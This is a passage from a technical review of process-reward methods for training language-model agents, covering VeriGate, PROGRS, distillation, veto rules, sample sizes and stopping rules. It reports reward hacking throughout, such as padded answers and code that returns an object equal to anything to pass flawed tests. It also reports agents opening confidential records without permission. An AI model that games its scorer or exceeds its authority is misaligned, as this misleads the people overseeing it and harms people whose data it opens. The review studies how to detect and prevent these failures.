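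Agrawal and colleagues also compared the trained policies using a second PRM that was not used in training. The policy trained on whole-solution scores averaged 0.51 on the training PRM but only 0.03 on the second. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so it had adapted less to the peculiarities of one scorer. Its higher score on the second PRM may reflect better reasoning, but the verified outcome did not improve, and both policies gave correct answers in under 2% of these attempts.

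The paper proves that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if a policy raises or rescales every c in a group by the same amount. This removes one kind of reward hacking, but a new trick normally appears in only one or two rollouts at first, and it does raise those rollouts' advantages.

The main risk is that VeriGate relies on the PRM exactly when there is no successful rollout to check it against. The four failed rollouts in the ten-turn example have 1, 2, 5 and 10 checks. If the scorer again gives 1 for a check and 0 for submitting, the mean of c is 3.52 and the standard deviation is 2.97. The first check in the rollout that never submitted then gets an advantage of +2.18, and every submission gets −1.19, so the update would teach the agent not to submit. Tasks with mixed results would encourage submitting, so the risk is greatest when the policy fails at nearly everything.

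### Comparing failures with each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) use process scores in every group but limit what a wrong answer can gain from them. Their method, PROGRS, appears in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. A correct rollout keeps its process score S. From a wrong rollout's score, the method subtracts the average score of all the wrong rollouts in the group:

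A = A_outcome + λ × S, if the answer is correct

A = A_outcome + λ × (S − average S of wrong rollouts), if it is wrong

In one case, a model had to maximise an expression in four variables. It assumed all four were equal and got 0.75, when the true maximum is about 0.81. Its reasoning was fluent and received a process score of 0.736. Subtracting the average score of the wrong rollouts in its group, 0.643, reduced its bonus before weighting to 0.093.

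The researchers justify this subtraction as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update. That would be right if they subtracted the same average from every rollout, but they subtract it only from wrong ones. A better explanation of why it helps so much is that a positive bonus for every wrong rollout makes wrong answers more likely, and the subtraction removes that push.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and eight rollouts per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 68.4% for training on outcomes alone. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 67.8%. PROGRS also lowers S when the scores of neighbouring steps vary a lot, and without that adjustment accuracy was 71.8%. The comparison excludes the computing time added by the PRM. At 7 billion parameters, PROGRS scored higher than the better outcome-only run on three benchmarks, including MATH-500 (81.5% to 77.3%),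 and lower on the other three, including the 2023 AMC competition (57.0% to 66.0%).

The subtraction guarantees only that wrong rollouts get no bonus on average, so an individual one can still end up with a positive advantage. At λ = 1, a process score 0.5 above the average of the wrong rollouts adds 0.5 to a wrong rollout's advantage. If four of eight rollouts are correct, a wrong one starts at −1 and ends at −0.5. If only one of eight is correct, it starts at −0.38 and ends at +0.12. When all eight fail, the advantages depend only on the process scores, as in VeriGate.

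### Learning from a teacher instead of a scorer

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token without a separate scorer. The policy, here called the student, attempts a task, and a stronger model, the teacher, supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training reduces the difference between the two, usually measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

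Suppose the student would submit with probability 0.6 and check again with probability 0.4, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. It is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student gains nothing from an extra check unless the teacher would also have made it. The student also gets feedback even if all its attempts fail.

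Verma calls this a process reward with no learned scorer to exploit, if the teacher is valid. The claim holds when training compares the two models on text the student has already written. If the developer instead uses the divergence as a reinforcement learning reward for whole attempts, the student might raise its reward by writing text on which the two models already agree, such as repetition.

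The result then depends heavily on the teacher, because the student copies its mistakes, including any habit of opening records without permission, and isn't rewarded for doing better. In the film-editing study, two forms of self-distillation did worse than the untrained model. Verma also lists several technical failures. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, the comparison is meaningless and the student never improves. If a developer compresses the teacher to save memory, its probabilities can become too noisy, so Verma recommends first comparing the compressed and original teachers on about 100 prompts. Training must also leave out text that came from tools, or the student learns to imitate search results. If training continues too long, the student's answers become less varied and it does worse on new tasks.

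Verma cites a report by the Qwen team that distillation reached a leading mathematics score with roughly a tenth of the computation of reinforcement learning. Verma's own test was less informative because it used school mathematics problems that were too easy to reveal a difference. The starting model already scored 89.5%, and the distilled model scored 90.5%.

The table compares all these methods. Only potential-based shaping, GRM and ADOPS come with a proof about the best policy.

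| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Leaves the best policy unchanged if Φ is zero at every ending | A good potential is hard to find | No effect with one total per rollout; rewards endless attempts if a time limit doesn't count as an ending |
| GRM | Process rewards add up to zero in every attempt | One subtraction per step | No effect with one total per rollout; can mislead step-by-step credit |
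| ADOPS | Every success earns more than every failure | Needs completed attempts and a predictable environment | Nobody has shown that it improves a trained language model |
| Minimum step score | More steps can't raise the process credit | A PRM and some verified answers | Empty answers, one enormous step, repetition |
| Clipping and differences | Limits the total process credit | A PRM and a well-chosen threshold | Very short answers; wrong solutions with a good first step |
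| Gate on success | A completely wrong answer earns no process credit | Loses the signal when every rollout fails | Gaming among successful attempts |
| Process scores only when every rollout fails | Outcomes alone decide in mixed groups | A PRM for the failed groups | Scorer errors on tasks the policy never solves |
| Comparing failures with each other | Wrong rollouts get no process bonus on average | A PRM for every rollout | A fluent wrong answer can still gain when successes are rare |
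| Distillation | No separate scorer to exploit | A strong, compatible teacher | Copies the teacher's faults and loses variety |

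## Deciding whether to keep the process reward

There is no accepted standard for how much evidence a developer needs before keeping a process reward. The four requirements in the table come from separate studies, and nobody has tested them together.

| Evidence | Error it guards against | Keep | Change | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer ranks known attempts well | Training towards work that the scorer overrates | Selection error is low, and no common bad habit outscores sound work | Errors cluster in one kind of attempt, such as padded ones | The ranking is close to guessing |
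| The combined run beats the outcome-only baseline on verified outcomes across training seeds | Mistaking a lucky run for an improvement | The gain is larger than chance differences between runs | The gain appears only on some kinds of task | There is no gain, or a loss |
| Authority violations and harm do not rise | Accepting better results that came from forbidden or harmful actions | The test rules out a rise above an agreed margin | They rise, but a penalty or a stricter scorer removes the rise | They stay high after such changes |
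| The gain holds at the last checkpoint as well as the best one | Choosing a temporary or lucky peak | Both checkpoints beat the baseline | Results peak and then decline | The peak disappears on new tasks |

The scorer audit comes first because it needs no training, but it has no general pass mark. In the runs on authorisation gates, scorers with a selection error below 0.1 did little harm and most of those near 0.2 did a lot, but those runs covered only one kind of task. Arunkumar and colleagues advise a developer choosing between two flawed scorers to take the pessimistic one, and any scorer that rewards completeness should also penalise irrelevant material. Training a different model is unlikely to fix a bad scorer. In the group's repeat experiments, the scorer that ignored padding overrated explanations by 0.14 to 0.31 whichever model they trained.

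If a policy trained with the process reward only matches the outcome-only baseline, that is a reason to drop the process reward, because the scorer uses computing time and gives the policy another signal to game. After any change to the scorer or its weight, the developer has to repeat the whole comparison, since a change that fixes one problem can cause another.

### Why one weighted score is not enough

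Suppose a developer ranks policies by their success rate minus twice their violation rate. A policy that succeeds in 50% of attempts and never breaks a rule scores 0.50. A policy that succeeds in 60% and breaks a rule in 2% scores 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56, so it ranks higher. If the violations are reading confidential bank records, the extra successes don't help the people whose records the agent opened.

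*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes Praxa, a system that avoids this trade. Praxa checks and carries out the actions that an AI agent proposes, and it has rules for deciding whether a new version of an agent's workflow qualifies to replace the old one. A gain elsewhere can't make up for a violation in any of five protected dimensions: authorisation, safety, software contracts (agreed rules for how components interact), grounding in evidence, and correctly structured output. The new version must also be at least as effective as the old one, stay within time and cost limits, pass a review, and do better on at least one measure from held-out or adversarial tests.

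Praxa compares workflows rather than training runs, but a developer can apply the same rule to a process reward by requiring the policy to pass separate tests for success, authority and safety. The evidence for the rule is still limited. In one early run, a veto on a protected dimension kept the old version in place. In a later comparison, both versions completed all 180 trials without a protected violation, and the new one used 37% fewer tokens. Creadore had changed the system before the later comparison, after seeing earlier results, and doesn't claim that the comparison establishes safety in real use.

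Strict vetoes can also block useful changes when there is little data. If two policies both break a rule in 5% of attempts and the developer tests each one 48 times, the new policy will show more violations than the old one about 40% of the time by chance. Under an even stricter veto that rejects a policy for any violation, a policy that breaks a rule in 0.5% of attempts has a 59% chance of failing a test of 180 attempts, even if the policy it would replace is no better.

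For minor violations, this objection is right, and the developer should set an acceptable margin before the test. Creadore's plan for a future study proposes a margin of 1.5 percentage points for unauthorised requests. It also allows completion of permitted work to fall by no more than five points, so that a system can't pass by refusing everything. A single serious violation, such as an agent deleting a customer database, is enough to stop and investigate, because waiting for a statistically significant increase would mean waiting for more such violations. The veto doesn't have to be permanent, but the number of retests needs a limit, because a developer who keeps retesting until the policy passes will eventually get a pass by luck.

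### How many attempts a comparison needs

To compare two success rates, the approximate number of independent attempts needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The value 1.960 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For a rise from 50% to 55%, p is 0.525 and d is 0.05, so

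n = 2 × 7.85 × 0.2494 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570

A rise from 50% to 60% needs only about 390 attempts per arm, but a rise from 50% to 52% needs about 9,800.

Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, because the agent tends to fail a hard task every time. With m attempts per task and a correlation of ρ between them, each attempt counts as 1/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] of an independent one. Four attempts at each of 81 tasks make 324 attempts, but if ρ is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Giving both arms the same tasks recovers some of the lost information, because the developer can then compare the arms task by task.

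If a test finds no violations, the highest true rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

At n = 48 this gives about 6%, and a limit of 1% requires n = 299. In one of Creadore's tests, the system found every tool it needed in all 114 queries, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.59%. The queries fell into 14 families, and claiming a failure rate below 1% for each family would require 299 queries without a failure in each, or about 4,200 in total.

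Violations can also appear after training when a small test beforehand found none. Shen examined nine API tasks on which the untrained model had broken no rule in 36 attempts, and found violations after training. A model that breaks rules in about 8% of attempts could still produce 36 clean ones, so training may have created the behaviour or only made a rare behaviour more common.

When the baseline already has some violations, the developer needs to show that they haven't increased, which takes far more data. If both policies break a rule in 5% of attempts, ruling out a rise of 1.5 percentage points takes about 2,600 attempts per arm, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% significance level. Few of the experiments on authority or safety run close to that many attempts.

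### Repeating the training as well as the test

Testing one trained policy four times measures how much its behaviour varies between attempts, but not how the policy would have turned out with a different training seed. A claim about a process reward is about training, so it has to account for variation between seeds.

The experiments in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) give an idea of the size of this variation. The researchers trained two seeds for each of 84 setups, and the two scores differed by 0.90 points on average. If the noise in each run is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ, the average difference should be 1.13σ, so σ is 0.80 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.80 × √2 = 1.13, and chance alone can produce gaps of up to about 2.2 points. To detect a real gain of d points, each arm needs about

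2 × 7.85 × (0.80/d)²

training runs. That is ten runs for a gain of one point, and three or four for a gain of two. Other tasks will have a different σ, which the developer can estimate by repeating the outcome-only baseline a few times.

The uncertainty that researchers usually report leaves out variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), runs that differed only in seed varied by roughly twice the usual error bar. The paper concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for its method to measure.

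An average can also hide the fact that a process reward helps most runs but ruins a few. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) therefore uses two measures. One is the share of seeds in which the policy ends up exploiting the reward more often than it answers correctly, or loses more than half of its original accuracy. The other is performance with the loophole closed. A developer would need many runs to show that collapses are rare, because ten runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true collapse rate of 26%.

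### The best checkpoint and the last one

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on a rubric for medical answers reached its highest score on an outside test, 31.2%, near step 240. The rubric score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. In a science version of the experiment, the outside score fell 22 points from its peak. Comparing only the best checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) would have missed both declines.

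A developer with a good measure of the verified outcome can still deploy the checkpoint from the peak. But the highest score among many checkpoints is partly luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. It is safer to choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and compare the arms on another, choosing the baseline's checkpoint the same way.

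If benchmark performance peaks and then declines, that is usually a reason to change the process reward before dropping it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on scores from GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 on a medical benchmark at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained on scores from a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, kept improving to the end and reached 0.316. Both policies were trained with rubric rewards for complete answers, so these results are indirect evidence about step scores.

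### Watching a run and stopping it

| What to log | How often | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Process score and outcome reward, as separate numbers | Every update | The process score rises while the outcome reward falls |
| Verified outcome on held-out tasks | Every few updates | Repeated falls |
| Authority violations and harm, by type | With each check of the verified outcome | Any serious case, or a rise above the agreed margin |
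| Length, tool calls and repetition | Every update | A growing difference from the outcome-only baseline |
| Attempts cut off by a limit | Every update | A lasting rise |
| Groups in which every rollout has the same outcome | Every update | A rise, because the process score then decides more of the updates |

Separate logs also let the developer investigate new questions later without running the agents again. For example, Tsymbalov and colleagues applied different reward weights to 3,360 recorded attempts to see whether their conclusions depended on the original weights.

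Measures of length and repetition need a comparison, since no value is wrong in itself. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a score for repeated phrases rose from 11.51 for the untrained model to 13.58 after training on rubric rewards, while a different training method lowered it to 7.52. Length can also look normal throughout training, as it did in the authorisation study, where counting cited features would have revealed the padding within the first third. Unfinished attempts deserve particular attention if they can still earn process rewards, as they can in Xu and colleagues' method, which gives an incomplete attempt an outcome reward of zero but keeps the credit for its verified steps.

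A person or another model also has to read some of the attempts. The automatic monitors in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. They dated the start of reward hacking to the earliest suspicious step that later steps confirmed. With only three examples, a trick that appears in one attempt in five at a given step will be absent from the sample about half the time.

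A reasonable rule is to stop the run when the process score rises and the verified outcome falls over three successive checks, and the total fall is too large to be noise. Three falls in a row involve four measurements, which will come out in descending order once in 24 times even if the policy hasn't changed, so without the size requirement a long run would set off false alarms. With 300 independent attempts per check and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about four points, so the total fall should be at least eight points. The threshold can be smaller if each check uses more attempts.

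When performance appears to decline, the developer should first pause training and test the last few checkpoints on new tasks. If the decline is real, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before it and continue with a lower process-reward weight or none. Otherwise, training can resume. A drop can also be temporary, as when Choudhury's household agent lost half its success rate and recovered without intervention. If there is a serious violation, the developer should stop the run immediately.

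This rule won't stop a run in which results merely level off while the agent does more and more work. For that case, the developer can set a deadline for the run to beat the outcome-only baseline.

### Forecasting reward hacking before it appears

The stopping rule reacts only after results have begun to fall. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for an earlier warning in what a model has learned about its reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a 14-billion-parameter programming model, on tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let the program return an object that counts as equal to anything. The model's pass rate on these tests rose to 0.86, but its pass rate on a complete, hidden set of tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

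At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and what would explain a mismatch. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs for which all three answers received at least 4.

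The probe score passed 0.35 near step 124, and lasting reward hacking began near step 164. Hacking counted as lasting if it occurred in at least 25% of attempts at two checks in a row. The score also helped predict later hacking while hacking was still rare. Among checkpoints with hacking in less than 5% of attempts, the rate 20 steps later was 5% when the probe score was low and 37% when it was high.

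The 40-step lead is less useful if the developer already measures verified outcomes often, because success on the complete tests had peaked about 24 steps before the probe score reached 0.35. The researchers also picked that threshold to describe the runs they had, not to predict new ones. Probes are most attractive when checking the verified outcome is slow or expensive. But they require examples of the exploit, so they can't warn of a loophole nobody has thought of. The score also doesn't rank different models by risk. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher final score than the Qwen model (0.82 versus 0.78) but hacked less often (48% versus 65%).

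The experiment also suggests that, after halting a run, it is better to go back to a checkpoint from before the decline than to retrain a policy that has already learned to game its scorer. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was already hacking to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the probe score hardly changed. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and the rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Better rewards had suppressed the behaviour without removing what the model had learned. The experiment used tests of finished programs, so applying this result to step scores is an inference.

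Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to forecast before training begins when hacking will take over. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the training step at which at least half of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts would involve hacking. Across eight training recipes, the predicted median step was off by 11% on average. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 24%, which shows how much the timing varies between seeds. The timing depended on the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per task, as well as on the share of hacking before training. The simulator needs earlier runs on the same tasks and a reliable detector of hacking, and a developer starting on a new kind of work may have neither.

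### The film-editing agent

The film-editing study shows how the four requirements apply in practice. The fixed process-reward weight did not beat training on outcomes alone, so a developer should drop it for general use. It did improve results on Fine Cut, which is a reason to try process rewards on long jobs, but the decayed weight did better there too.

More frequent checks could have exposed the problem sooner. Zhao and colleagues saved a checkpoint every two updates but ran the validation tasks only every ten, with one attempt per task. They ran only two checks after the decline began, so the stopping rule, which required three falls in a row, could not have taken effect. If they had checked every saved checkpoint, three falls would have taken six updates, although 81 attempts per check might be too few to tell a small decline from noise.

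The decayed weight is promising. Its overall score comes from the last checkpoint rather than a selected peak, and its outcome reward in training averaged 0.394 over the final ten updates, compared with 0.356 with outcome rewards alone. However, the agent also took 26% more turns per attempt and made nearly twice as many tool calls. One of Praxa's conditions allows a new version at most 10% more steps, which would have ruled out this policy. Whether the better trailers justify the extra work depends on the user, so a developer should set such limits for each kind of task.

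The comparison most needs more training seeds, since the four evaluations of each task varied only the attempts, not the training run. A proper repeat would train the decayed-weight policy from the beginning, rather than from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint, and set the timing of the decay in advance. Nobody has measured how much scores vary between training runs, but if the standard deviation is 0.02, confirming a lead of 0.034 would take six or seven runs per arm.

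The scorer also needs to be tested on attempts of known quality. The researchers checked the format of its judgements and the evidence it cited, but they point out that this doesn't prove the judgements are correct.

The study did not measure whether the agent stayed within its authority or acted safely. The agent worked in a disposable sandbox without network access, which is sensible for training but gave it few chances to do anything forbidden or harmful. In a real studio, an editing agent might overwrite original footage, open files from another production or publish an unfinished cut. A test could make these actions possible, forbid them in the instructions, and count how often each policy takes them. If the study's 324 attempts per policy were independent, finding no violations would be just enough to show a rate below 1%, but the attempts cover only 81 tasks from six films.
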